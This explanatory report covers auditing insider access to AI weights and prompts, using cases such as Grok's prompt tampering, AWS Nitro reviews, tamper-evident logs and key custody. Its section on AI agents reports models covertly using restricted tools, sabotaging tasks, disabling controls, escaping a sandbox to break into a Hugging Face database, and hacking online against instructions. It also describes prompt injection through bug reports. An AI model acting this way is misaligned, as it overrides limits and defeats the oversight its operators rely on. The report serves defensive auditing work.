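In May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduced xAI's explanation that someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI attributed the behaviour to the prompt alone, so on its account the weights had not changed.

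xAI said its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented" and promised further checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review. VentureBeat noted that the company did not name anyone or explain how the change got past the approval process. Whoever made the change might have written directly to the live settings, used an emergency procedure or approved their own edit. An auditor would need to know which route was used, because closing one may leave the others open.

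Grok had a similar incident in February, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It briefly censored sources that discussed Musk and Donald Trump spreading misinformation, and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had pushed an unapproved prompt change. The company's statements do not establish whether both edits used the same route, but three months after the first, xAI's controls still allowed someone to change the prompt without review.

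xAI reversed the May edit, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. It also set up a round-the-clock monitoring team and began publishing Grok's prompts. Publication turned out to be incomplete. In July, after Grok had produced antisemitic answers, xAI blamed a prompt containing a sentence that the programmer Simon Willison could not find anywhere in the published history. He called the manual publishing process inadequate and suggested updating the public copy automatically with each new release.

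Users noticed the May edit quickly because the answers were so out of place. An insider who made a chatbot slightly more favourable to one company would probably go unnoticed for much longer, so an operator should not rely on users to detect unauthorized edits.

### NCC Group's review of AWS Nitro

Amazon Web Services (AWS) claims that none of its staff can log in to the host machines that run customers' virtual servers on its Nitro System. Administrators instead send a limited set of commands through APIs that have no function for reading customers' data.

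AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to examine seven claims about this design, including that there is no login, that AWS records every use of the administrative APIs, and that the machines run only tested and signed software. Redford and Kuan (2023) concluded that the design fully supported all seven claims in *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, the German edition of NCC Group's report.

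The reviewers interviewed several of Nitro's most senior engineers, including the lead developer, and read internal design documents on an AWS system. They did no hands-on testing and did not examine in detail how AWS had built the components. They stated that they could not vouch for the accuracy of what AWS had told them, or for whether the finished system matched the design. They also excluded:

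- the hypervisor, which is the software that divides a machine among customers;
- the special Nitro cards that control the machine, along with their firmware and software;
- the wider services that control AWS's virtual servers;
- the building and its physical security.

These exclusions matter a great deal for a claim about insiders and physical access. A bug in the hypervisor could give an administrator access that the design does not provide, and the review does not cover a technician who attacks the hardware. The review is still useful evidence, because a hidden login for AWS staff in the design would have made the claim false, however carefully everything else was tested. Redford and Kuan also describe limits that would contain misuse, such as short-lived access tokens and quotas on how many systems one person's actions can affect.

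In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, AWS vice-president Liguori wrote that NCC Group had "affirmed our claims". He quoted its full conclusion, which opens "As a matter of design", but readers could easily miss how much those words exclude. According to Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge*, AWS's service terms now include the promise that its staff have no access. This gives customers a contractual commitment but no new evidence about the machines. AWS has also developed a small hypervisor component that alone controls access to customers' data. Its size makes formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, more practical. This work addresses part of what the 2023 review left out.

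NCC Group used the same method for a later review of Amazon EKS, which manages clusters of customers' software. Natesan and Leadbeater (2025), in *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service Platform Architecture Security Review*, confirmed eight claims, including that several people must review and approve any change to the administrative APIs. They found no emergency procedure that bypassed the normal controls, and saw evidence that staff received access only for limited periods while on call. But their scope excluded machine accounts and who could obtain those accounts' credentials. At the invented operator, a review with that scope would have missed the route open to 60 engineers.

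Both reviews cover AWS's staff but not its customers' staff. If the hypothetical operator rented Nitro machines, its own 40 administrators could still log in to its virtual servers and change the prompt.

### Design and operation

NCC Group assessed whether AWS's controls would work if AWS built and ran them as described. To check the design of the hypothetical operator's dual authorization rule, an auditor would confirm that the system requires a second approval and that no one can bypass it. To check the rule's operating effectiveness from March to May, the auditor would match every change to the weights with approvals from two different people and confirm that the rule was never turned off.

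An auditor needs to check both whether a company follows its access rules and whether those rules are strong enough, because a company can follow a weak rule perfectly. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points to this problem in an Illinois law, SB 315, which will require outside audits from January 2028. The auditors will check whether AI companies follow their own safety plans, but not whether the plans are any good, so a company could pass even if its plan lets one engineer change the system prompt.

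### Finding five bad sessions among 10,000

Auditors often test operating effectiveness on a sample. Suppose that administrators at the invented operator misused their access in five of the year's 10,000 privileged sessions, and the auditor reads the records of 60 chosen at random. Any particular session has a 0.6 per cent chance of being in the sample, so the chance of finding at least one of the five is:

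1 − (1 − 60/10,000)⁵ ≈ 1 − 0.994⁵ ≈ 3 per cent

The auditor would therefore miss all five about 97 per cent of the time. Larger samples improve the chance of finding at least one, but slowly. The hours below are based on an auditor who takes 20 minutes to read each session and always recognises misuse.

| Sessions read | Chance of finding at least one of the five | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|
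| 60 | 3% | 20 |
| 500 | 23% | 167 |
| 1,000 | 41% | 333 |
| 2,500 | 76% | 833 |
| 4,500 | 95% | 1,500 |

A sample of 60 sessions is reasonable for finding common lapses. If administrators skipped the approval step in 5 per cent of sessions, the auditor would have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. But 60 clean sessions do not rule out a few deliberate abuses, and an auditor who reports only that the sample contained no exceptions may suggest that they do.

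The auditor can do much better by first having a computer search all 10,000 sessions for warning signs, such as no matching work request, a change to permissions, or an unusually large read from the weight store. Suppose 200 sessions have such signs and four of the five abusive ones are among them. Reading 60 of the 200 at random gives a 76 per cent chance of finding at least one, the same as reading 2,500 sessions chosen at random from the whole year. Reading all 200 would take 67 hours and uncover all four.

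Searching session logs for signs of abuse works only as well as the auditor can guess what abuse looks like. An insider who knows the warning signs can wait for a genuine work request and make the harmful change during the same session. The auditor should keep the search criteria from the administrators and also read some sessions at random, in case the criteria miss a whole type of abuse. Neither searching nor random reading can find a session that is missing from the logs.

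Access limits that the system enforces reduce the number of sessions in which abuse is possible. If the hypothetical operator's system allowed access to the weights and prompt only in the 150 sessions a year that needed it, the auditor could read all 150 in 50 hours. The auditor would also have to test whether the system blocked that access in the other 9,850 sessions.

Some limits can contain theft even after an insider has gained access. Thiergart and colleagues want physical limits on how fast data can leave the isolated areas that hold the weights. Their design is for internal networks, but the idea could also help a service that sends out text. The invented operator returns ten million answers a day at 2,000 bytes each, or 20 gigabytes. With a daily limit of 40 gigabytes, a thief using all the spare capacity would need 50 days to send out the one-terabyte model, instead of under 15 minutes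 without the limit. The thief must not be able to raise the limit, and the limit would not stop a technician from leaving with a drive.

### AI agents as account holders

An operator that correctly counts its 40 administrators may still omit the AI agents that write code, repair servers or answer support requests, even though they also use accounts and credentials.

In a June 2026 memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, Pistillo and colleagues describe a similar gap in government. They define insider risk as authorized access combined with actions that can cause harm, whether or not the insider intends it. An AI model can meet both criteria, but most US government policies on insiders refer to "a person" or to personnel, so they may not cover it. A private operator whose access reviews start from the payroll would also miss it.

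For each agent, the auditor should record which accounts it can use, which model runs it, and who can give it instructions. Anyone who can instruct an agent may be able to use its rights indirectly, so the auditor should give the agent its own arrows in the graph. Suppose a maintenance agent at the invented operator can change the serving settings and accepts tasks from 200 engineers. All 200 can change those settings through the agent unless it refuses to do so for them. An outsider may also be able to change them if the agent reads customers' bug reports and follows instructions hidden in them.

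An agent may also go beyond the rights it was given. Pistillo and colleagues cite experiments in which models covertly used restricted tools, sabotaged tasks or tried to disable the controls on them, but caution that models may not behave this way in real use. Events in July 2026 made the concern less hypothetical. As Transformer reported, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another OpenAI model ignored an instruction to keep its results private and hacked its way onto the internet to post them. The auditor should therefore test whether an agent can get out of its assigned environment, as well as list its official permissions.

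Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing agents in the conditions they will work in, monitoring them continuously, and defining in advance which behaviour will lead the operator to revoke their access. An auditor can test revocation by having the operator revoke an agent's credentials mid-task. If 50 copies of the agent are running, all 50 should stop, including any that have opened sessions under other accounts.

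The memorandum calls the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by people. Auditors should count models alongside people when they list who has access, but the two need some different controls. An auditor can put an agent through the same temptation thousands of times before release, which is impossible with an employee. However, one agent may open more sessions in a day than an administrator does in a year. Two copies of the same model also should not count as two independent approvers, because the same misleading input may fool both.

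### When enough authorized people collude

For each route, the auditor can record the smallest number of people who could use it to change the system without setting off an alert. At the hypothetical operator, an ordinary change to the weights might require two administrators, while a single backup administrator could restore an altered copy. The operator could then claim only that a change requires one dishonest person. Requiring a third approval for ordinary changes would not strengthen that claim until the operator closed the backup route.

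Once every route requires at least two people, raising the number to three makes a successful attack less likely. Suppose each of the 40 administrators independently has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to cheat. The chance that at least one is willing is 33 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for at least two and 0.7 per cent for at least three. They would also have to find one another without alerting an honest colleague. But assuming independence is optimistic. A foreign intelligence service may recruit several people in the same team, and a senior manager may persuade three honest administrators that an improper change is legitimate.

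Some safeguards can still work when administrators collude, provided other people control them. If the administrators cannot change the limit on outgoing data, they may be unable to send out the weights quickly, and records held outside the company may expose them later. These protections fail if the people who control them join the conspiracy. The operator cannot fully eliminate this problem, because some group of authorized people must always be able to change the system in order to repair and update it.

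## Testing whether the logs would show tampering

Records held outside the company may expose colluding administrators, but only if the administrators cannot interfere with them first. Most of these records are logs, running lists of events such as logins, file reads and changes to settings. For each log, the auditor asks whether the people whose actions it records could stop, alter or delete it.

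Insiders can often tamper with the logs on an ordinary server. The operating system writes its log to a file on the same machine, where an administrator can open the file and remove a line. The operator can send every entry to a separate log server, but then whoever runs that server can remove the line. A tamper-evident log lets someone else detect the removal, though it doesn't prevent it.

### Hash chains

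The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each hash depends on every entry so far. If *eᵢ* is entry number *i*, the log server computes:

*hᵢ* = hash(*hᵢ₋₁*, *eᵢ*)

Suppose entry 501 records that an administrator replaced the weights, and the administrator rewrites it as a routine restart. The entry no longer matches its stored hash, *h*₅₀₁. Each hash is computed partly from the one before it, so to hide the change the administrator has to replace *h*₅₀₁ and every later hash.

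An administrator who controls the log server can do that in seconds, and the new chain will contain no errors. They can also delete the last 20 entries, leaving a shorter but valid chain. To detect either change, someone needs a copy of a later hash, kept where the administrator cannot reach it. If the auditor wrote down *h*₉₀₀ last week and the log now has a different *h*₉₀₀, or only 880 entries, somebody has changed the log.

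Hash chains are slow to check in a large log, because to confirm that one entry belongs to a chain with a known final hash, the auditor has to process every entry after it.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes this check much faster. For a log of eight entries, the log server builds the tree as follows:

1. Hash each entry separately to get A, B, C, D, E, F, G and H.
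2. Hash these in pairs, so that AB = hash(A, B), and likewise for CD, EF and GH.
3. Hash the results in pairs to get ABCD and EFGH.
4. Hash those two together to get a single value, called the root.

Changing any entry changes the root. The log server signs the root and gives it to the auditor, who can then check an entry without seeing the rest of the log. For the third entry, the server sends an inclusion proof consisting of D, AB and EFGH. The auditor hashes the entry to get C, combines C with D to get CD, combines AB with CD to get ABCD, and combines that with EFGH. If the result equals the signed root, the entry is in the log.

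An inclusion proof for a log of eight entries needs three hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. If each of the hypothetical operator's 20,000 servers logged about 147 events a day, a year's log would hold about one billion (2³⁰) entries. A proof would then need 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes.

An auditor also needs a consistency proof, which shows that nobody has removed or rewritten old entries as the log grew. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had six entries, so that the root was hash(ABCD, EF). The log now has eight entries, and the server sends ABCD, EF and GH. The auditor recomputes the old root from ABCD and EF, then combines EF with GH to get EFGH, and ABCD with EFGH to get the new root. If the old root matches the saved one and the new root matches the log's current one, the first six entries are unchanged. In a log of 2³⁰ entries, the proof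 needs at most 31 hashes, or 992 bytes.

The server may fail to produce a consistency proof for an innocent reason. For example, an engineer who restores the log server from yesterday's backup erases a day of entries. The auditor would still have to treat that day as lacking evidence, because the tree reveals deletions but cannot restore the entries. The operator therefore needs a second copy of the entries, under different administrators.

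### Why the log needs outside witnesses

A dishonest log administrator can keep two trees, one with the true entry 501 and one with the false entry, and show one to the security team and the other to the auditor. Each tree has a valid root and valid proofs, so the two groups would discover the deception only if they compared roots.

Witnesses, which are outside organisations that countersign each new root, make that comparison routine. A witness signs only after checking a consistency proof from the last root it signed. An honest witness that has signed a root from one tree will therefore refuse a root from the other, and readers of the log reject any root that lacks enough witness signatures. Public logs of released software can use the same method. Witnessing takes few resources, since a witness has to keep only the latest root. The hashes it receives need not reveal what the entries contain.

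The number of signatures readers require determines how many dishonest witnesses it takes to support two conflicting logs. Suppose the invented operator has five witnesses and readers require three signatures. One dishonest witness can then support both logs by signing one root alongside two honest witnesses and the other root alongside the other two. If readers require four signatures, at least three witnesses must be dishonest. But no new root can be accepted while two witnesses are offline, so the operator has to choose between stronger protection and fewer interruptions.

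Witnesses also cannot protect an entry until they have signed a root that includes it. If the operator sends them a root every ten minutes, a log administrator has up to ten minutes to alter an entry undetected. And if an administrator submits a false entry, the witnesses' signatures will help preserve it.

### Performing known actions and looking for them

The mathematics covers only what reaches the log. To test whether privileged actions are recorded properly, the auditor can have an administrator perform a list of them at known times, then check that each action appears in the log under the right person's name and raises an alert. A manager outside the administrators' group should approve the list, and the security team should not know when the test will happen.

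| Agreed action | What the log should record | A failure the test may expose |
|---|---|---|
| Read the weights from a test account | The account, the file, the time and the amount read | The storage system records changes but not reads |
| Load a harmlessly altered copy on a spare server | The old and new hashes and both approvers | Only the release system's machine account appears |
| Edit the system prompt directly in a test database | The person and the exact change | Only edits through the usual web form appear |
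| Log in with the emergency account | The person who took the password, as well as the account | Nobody can tell which administrator it was |
| Stop the logging program on one server | An alert from a different machine | The server goes quiet and nobody notices |
| Give an AI agent a task that changes a setting | The agent, and the person who gave it the task | Only the agent's account appears |

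If the log correctly records all 60 test actions, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the log misses fewer than about 5 per cent of similar actions. An insider will look for an action unlike those tested, so the auditor learns more by testing every known route to the weights and the prompt than by repeating the same login 60 times.

The administrator should then try to remove the evidence, using only their usual permissions. They might edit the file on the server, delete the entries from the central store, or disconnect the server before it sends its entries there. They could also shorten the retention period, or generate so many entries that the newest overwrite the oldest. If any of these works without triggering an alert, the log is poor evidence of what anyone with the same permissions did, even if it uses strong hashes.

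Even an honest operator can lack the logs an auditor needs if its system deletes them too soon. The testable claim about the invented operator covers the 92 days from 1 March to 31 May. If the system deletes entries after 30 days, an auditor who arrives on 1 June will have almost nothing from March or April.

### Comparing records that different people control

An insider who can falsify one log may forget another, or have no access to it. Suppose the hypothetical operator's session log shows only that an administrator logged in at 2:10 a.m. and restarted a server. The storage log shows that the same account read a terabyte of data, and a network counter shows that a terabyte left the server. Either the session log is incomplete or somebody else was using the account. Badge records might help determine which, although an administrator working from home wouldn't appear in them.

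Any one of these records may mislead. If an intern did use Linwei Ding's badge while he was in China, as prosecutors allege, a login from China on the same day would have contradicted the door records. But comparing the two records adds little if the same administrators can edit both.

The auditor can also search for gaps. If entry 48,112 is followed by entry 48,115, two entries are missing. A careful insider would renumber the remaining entries, so the auditor also needs the witnessed roots. If a server that normally logs something every minute logged nothing for 40 minutes, that gap needs an explanation, even if the entry numbers are unbroken.

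Auditors need to check clocks against an independent time source. Suppose the clock on the approval system is 12 minutes slow. An administrator changes the weights at 10:00 and gets approval at 10:10, but the system records the approval at 9:58, so it appears to have come before the change. Anyone able to set that clock back could backdate approvals deliberately.

Finally, the auditor must find out who administers the logs. If six of the invented operator's 40 administrators also run the log store, the logs are weak evidence of what those six did unless outsiders hold copies or witnessed roots. Giving the job to a separate team solves this only if the 40 cannot reset that team's passwords or restore its servers from a backup. The auditor can find such routes with the access graph described earlier, provided it includes the log store as an asset.

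### xAI's allegation against Xuechen Li

In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had helped develop and train Grok. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that on 25 July he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. It also alleges that he tried to hide this by deleting his browser history and system logs, and renaming and compressing the files before uploading them. xAI says Li admitted this in meetings, with his lawyer present, and in a handwritten statement.

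No ruling reported so far has endorsed the claim about the logs. On 2 September 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Li to hand over his devices and accounts for examination and forbade him to delete relevant data (*Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, 2025). The judge found enough evidence for a temporary order but made no specific finding about deleted logs. Li's lawyer had conceded early in the hearing that the judge would issue an order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

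The FBI was also investigating. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's commentary, reports that Li invoked his right against self-incrimination in response to many of xAI's requests. On 9 September the judge required him to give evidence but let him assert that right question by question.

xAI's separate lawsuit against OpenAI, which had offered Li a job, did not settle the matter either. The judge dismissed it in June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reported. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) adds that xAI may not amend that complaint again. The ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and left open whether Li had deleted anything.

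If xAI's account is accurate, deleting the logs did not hide the copying. The company says it found the copying on 11 August during a routine review of logs from separate security software, built to detect and prevent data theft. A fairly ordinary log apparently survived and exposed the copying, so the complaint supports a narrower conclusion than *What the recent xAI case taught us about insider risk*, an SC Media opinion column which argues that insiders who evade detection make traditional monitoring largely ineffective. An auditor would want to know whether Li could have deleted the surviving log too.

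The delay in detection is more worrying. By xAI's dates, the company discovered the copying 17 days after it happened and ten days after Li had left. xAI also lists SOC 2 Type II compliance among its protections, so an independent report on its controls evidently did not guarantee quick detection. An auditor can measure this delay by having a volunteer upload a harmless file to personal storage and timing how long the security team takes to ask about it.

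The company's logs also cover only its own systems. xAI alleges that Li changed the password of the account holding the files on the day it confronted him, and later said he could not remember the new password. Investigators could see that files had left but not where they might have gone next. Beck Reed Riden argues that tracing a stolen file's influence on a finished AI model may be impossible without deep access to the competitor's systems, so the original record of copying may be the best evidence available.

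### What an accurate log can miss

A log can contain everything it was configured to record and still omit an important event. Operators often don't log file reads, because programs read files far more often than they change them. If a log records only changes, an insider could copy the weights without creating an entry, and every inclusion and consistency proof would still be valid. The auditor should therefore examine the history of the log's settings as closely as its contents.

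If someone steals an administrator's login and uses it to make a change, the log will correctly record the administrator's account but lead investigators to the wrong person. Details such as the device and its location can cast doubt on who used the account, but they would all match if the thief used the administrator's own unlocked laptop.

Access below the operating system, through a removed drive or the management plane, may leave nothing in the server's log except a restart. The management controllers keep their own logs, which the operator should collect separately. However, someone with full control of a controller may be able to clear its log.

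Theft is hardest to detect when it looks like normal work. If researchers at the invented operator open the weights 50 times a day for experiments, the log will contain 18,250 authorised reads after a year, and one of them might be the first step in a theft. The entry for that read would be accurate and complete. The auditor may learn more by tracing where the data went next, which requires records from the researcher's machine as well as the weight store.

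### Traffic volume and private prompts

Nobody can record everything that moves through an AI cluster. If each of the invented operator's 20,000 servers has a network connection of 400 gigabits a second, together they could send a thousand terabytes every second, equivalent to a thousand copies of the model.

Operators instead keep summaries that show which machines connected, when, and how much data they exchanged. At 1,000 connections a minute for each server and 100 bytes for each summary, these would fill about 2.9 terabytes a day. Storing that much is expensive but feasible. The volume would also be manageable for the tree, since proving that it includes a given summary would take only 44 hashes even with a year of summaries in it.

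The summaries don't show what the data was, and size alone is a poor clue inside the cluster. If 200 servers restart each day and each loads the weights, a one-terabyte transfer is routine. It would stand out much more at the edge of the network, because the operator sends users only about 20 gigabytes of answers a day. An auditor with little time should test the alerts there first.

If users' prompts take up about as much space as the answers, a year of both would fit in 15 terabytes, so the operator could easily store them all. These records could help investigators find a backdoor's trigger after someone had used it, but they would also give insiders a large new collection of private conversations to steal.

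The operator can limit the harm by logging each answer's time and size, along with hashes of the weights and system prompt that produced it, and keeping the text elsewhere for a short period. When an auditor needs to see sensitive text, Brundage and colleagues suggest either showing it to part of the audit team on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. A summary protects users better, but the auditor must trust the summarising system, which the operator's administrators may be able to alter.

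Users may also have a legal right to have their conversations erased, which conflicts with a tamper-evident log's purpose of exposing erasure. One solution is to log only a cryptographic commitment to each conversation. The random number in the commitment stops an outsider from hashing likely messages until one matches, and the operator can later delete the number and the text without changing the tree. However, if an attacker used a backdoor in March and the operator erased the conversation in April, an investigator in June could confirm that a conversation took place but could not recover the trigger.

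## Testing how cryptographic keys are kept

A log server signs each new root with a private key. An insider who copied that key could sign a false root on any machine, and only the outside witnesses could stop it. Signatures on code and weights have the same weakness, because a valid signature identifies the key but not who used it. The auditor needs to find out who can use each important key, who can copy it, and whether anyone would notice.

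### What a thief could do with each key

| Key | Purpose | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight encryption | Makes the stored weights readable | Read any encrypted copy they can get, including one stolen earlier |
| Weight signing | Shows that the operator approved a weights file | Make altered weights pass the signature check |
| Code signing | Shows that the operator approved a software package | Make malicious serving software pass the same check |
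| Attestation | Signs a machine's report of the software it loaded | Make a tampered machine look clean |
| Administrator login | Shows who is logging in | Act under the administrator's name |
| Log signing | Signs the root of the log | Support a false version of the log, unless the witnesses refuse it |

If someone steals a signing key, the operator can set its servers to reject it. It can't do the same for a stolen encryption key, because the thief may already have an encrypted copy of the weights on a drive at home. An encryption key is also easy to carry out, since a typical one is 32 bytes long and fits on a slip of paper as 64 hexadecimal characters. A daily limit on outgoing data that might delay the theft of the weights by weeks would not delay the theft of the key.

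An insider may not need to steal a key to misuse it. The SolarWinds attackers inserted their code before the company's own systems signed the update. The auditor should therefore make separate lists of the people and programs that can request a signature and those that can copy the key.

### The life of a weight-encryption key

Suppose the invented operator encrypts its weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a master key. The master key is held in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that stores keys and uses them without releasing them. This arrangement is common because HSMs are too slow to encrypt a terabyte. The operator can keep the encrypted data key beside the encrypted weights, since neither can be decrypted without the HSM.

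When a server starts, it calls the HSM to decrypt the data key. The HSM should do so only if remote attestation has proved that the server loaded approved software. The server then decrypts the weights into memory and runs the model. The table shows where an insider could find the data key or the weights unencrypted.

| Stage | Data key unencrypted | Weights unencrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | On the machine that first encrypts the weights | On the same machine, and in the original file until someone deletes it |
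| Storage | Nowhere, if only the HSM can decrypt it | Nowhere, apart from forgotten copies |
| Release to a server | In the server's memory, at least while it loads the model | In the server's memory for as long as the model runs |
| Rotation | On the machine that replaces the old key with the new one | On the same machine, if it re-encrypts the weights |
| Destruction | In any copy that somebody saved | In any copy that a surviving key can decrypt |

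Encryption protects the weights on a drive that a technician pulls out of the weight store, but not the weights in the memory of 20,000 running servers. Thiergart and colleagues want to reduce this exposure by having AI chips decrypt the weights internally, with keys that the rest of the server cannot read. Even then, the weights are unencrypted inside the chip while it computes.

Operators rotate keys by replacing them at intervals, but a report of rotation can be misleading. The operator might only have created a new master key and used it to encrypt the same data key again. This takes a fraction of a second, but anyone who saved the data key can still read the weights. To shut that person out of the stored copies, the operator has to encrypt the weights with a new data key, which takes about as long as hashing every copy. Neither method protects copies that have already left the operator's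 systems. The auditor should ask which method the operator used.

To destroy a key, the operator has to erase it from the HSM and from every backup. The auditor can watch the erasure and then check that a test server can no longer decrypt the old weights, but cannot prove that nobody kept a copy of the key.

### Hardware security modules and FIPS 140-3

To sign a file with a hardware security module (HSM), a program sends the HSM the file's hash and receives a signature, but never the key. An insider with permission to request signatures can still get a malicious file signed, so the auditor has to test those permissions as carefully as the device.

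Many HSMs can export a key for backup, encrypted with another key. If an administrator can choose an encryption key whose value they know, they can export the master key and decrypt it on a laptop. To test for this, the auditor can create a dummy key with the same settings as the real one and ask an administrator to get it out of the device by any means their permissions allow.

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for products that perform cryptography. Independent laboratories test products against it at four levels. The levels also cover software and login rules, but the physical requirements matter most against a technician who has half an hour alone at an open rack.

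| Level | Main physical requirement | What the technician would face |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts | Little to stop them opening the device, or to reveal that they had |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering | Visible damage, which helps only if someone inspects the device |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and circuits that erase the keys when someone opens a cover | Probable loss of the keys if they open a cover, but perhaps not if they drill elsewhere |
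| 4 | Sensors around the whole device that erase the keys if anyone breaks through from any side, and active protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | Sensors they would have to defeat without setting them off |

Thiergart and colleagues require at least Level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites. A FIPS certificate covers a particular model and firmware version in a particular configuration, so the auditor should check that all three match the installed device. The certificate doesn't show who at the hypothetical operator has the passwords.

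Automatic erasure also lets a technician destroy the keys on purpose. The operator therefore needs backups, and each backup is another place from which an insider could steal the keys.

### Witnessed key ceremonies

A key ceremony is a scripted meeting at which the custodians create an important key in front of witnesses. It might go like this:

1. The auditor picks one of several sealed HSMs at random and checks its serial number and firmware.
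2. An engineer erases the HSM, with no network connected.
3. Each custodian sets a PIN on a smart card that the HSM will recognise.
4. The HSM generates the key and displays a check value, which identifies the key without revealing it. Each witness writes the value down.
5. The custodians make an encrypted backup, restore it to a second HSM and confirm that the check value is the same.
6. Each custodian seals their card in a numbered bag, and everybody signs the record.

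A well-run ceremony is good evidence that nobody copied the key when it was new, but it cannot reveal a flaw in the HSM. An auditor who arrives months later has only the signed record and perhaps a video, both of which the operator supplied. For the most important keys, the auditor should ask for a new ceremony during the audit. The operator would then need to encrypt or sign its files again, which is a modest amount of work for a few copies of a one-terabyte model.

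### Approving the use of a key and splitting the key

Companies often say that three of five custodians "control" a key. This can describe two quite different designs.

In one arrangement, the whole key sits in a single hardware security module (HSM), which uses it only after three custodians insert their cards. The HSM's software counts the approvals, so anyone who can change the required number to one, or restore a backup to a device with different settings, can use the key without the custodians.

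In the second, nobody stores the whole key. The operator splits it into five shares, any three of which are enough to rebuild it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 6, which is absurdly short for a real key. The operator adds two random numbers, here 4 and 3, to make a formula:

*f*(*x*) = 6 + 4*x* + 3*x*²

Every calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by 17. The five custodians receive *f*(1) to *f*(5), which are 13, 9, 11, 2 and 16. The first three can calculate the key as 3 × 13 − 3 × 9 + 11 = 23, which leaves a remainder of 6. The first two know only that the key is 12 plus the third custodian's share. That share could be anything from 0 to 16, so all 17 possible keys remain equally likely.

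No software setting can reduce the number of shares needed. But when three custodians combine their shares, the machine they use holds the whole key, and anyone who controls that machine can copy it. Threshold signing avoids this problem for signatures. Each custodian's device uses its share to compute part of the signature, and another machine combines the parts without holding the key.

To test the first design, the auditor can have two custodians try to use a dummy key, and then ask the HSM's administrator to lower the number of custodians required. For the second design, the auditor should find out where the operator combines the shares and where it keeps their backups. If one safe holds copies of all five shares, anyone who can open it can reconstruct the key.

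Neither design suits every use. If 200 of the hypothetical operator's servers restart each day, three custodians cannot approve every release of the data key, so an automatic service has to do it. The custodians then protect only the master key and the rules for releasing the data key. An administrator who can change those rules, or read a server's memory, can get the data key without the custodians.

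### How much five custodians reduce the risk

Suppose each of the invented operator's five custodians has a 2 per cent chance of being compromised in a year, whether by a bribe, a threat or a grudge. If the five chances are independent, the probability that exactly *k* custodians are compromised is:

C(5, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(5 − *k*)

Here C(5, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from five. Adding up the relevant cases gives the middle column below. The last column assumes that each custodian has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable in an emergency.

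| Custodians needed | Chance that enough are compromised | Chance that too few are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.008% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.00008% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.0000003% | 41% |

Requiring three of the five custodians reduces the risk of theft from about 1 in 10 to about 1 in 13,000, and the operator could still use the key in most emergencies. Requiring all five would make theft even less likely but would lock the operator out far too often.

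These figures hold only if the custodians are the sole route to the key. Suppose one administrator can bypass the HSM by restoring a backup, and also has a 2 per cent chance of being compromised. The total risk is then:

1 − (0.98 × 0.99992) ≈ 2.0 per cent

That one administrator accounts for nearly all of the risk, and requiring four custodians instead of three would make almost no difference. If five administrators could bypass the HSM, the risk would return to 9.6 per cent, the same as if any custodian could act alone. The auditor should therefore spend more time looking for ways to bypass the custodians than checking how many there are.

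Like administrators, custodians may not be independent of one another, because one executive or government could pressure several of them at once. If there is a 1 per cent chance of an event that compromises at least three custodians together, the overall risk rises to about 1 per cent, roughly 130 times the figure in the table. Choosing custodians with different managers, employers and countries reduces this risk, though it makes meetings harder to arrange. The auditor should ask who pays each custodian and who can dismiss them.

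### Microsoft's stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, hackers used a single stolen Microsoft key to break into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The most thorough public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts. The review links the hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, to the Chinese government.

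The key signed login tokens, which tell the email service who a user is, so the hackers could use it to forge their own tokens. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But staff replaced keys of this type by hand, and Microsoft stopped replacing them in 2021 after a major outage linked to that process. Microsoft also had no automatic alert for old keys, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

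The signing key acquired in the Storm-0558 attack should have worked only for consumer accounts. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains that developers of its mail system wrongly assumed a software library would check whether a key was for consumer or business accounts. As a result, business mailboxes accepted access tokens signed with the consumer key.

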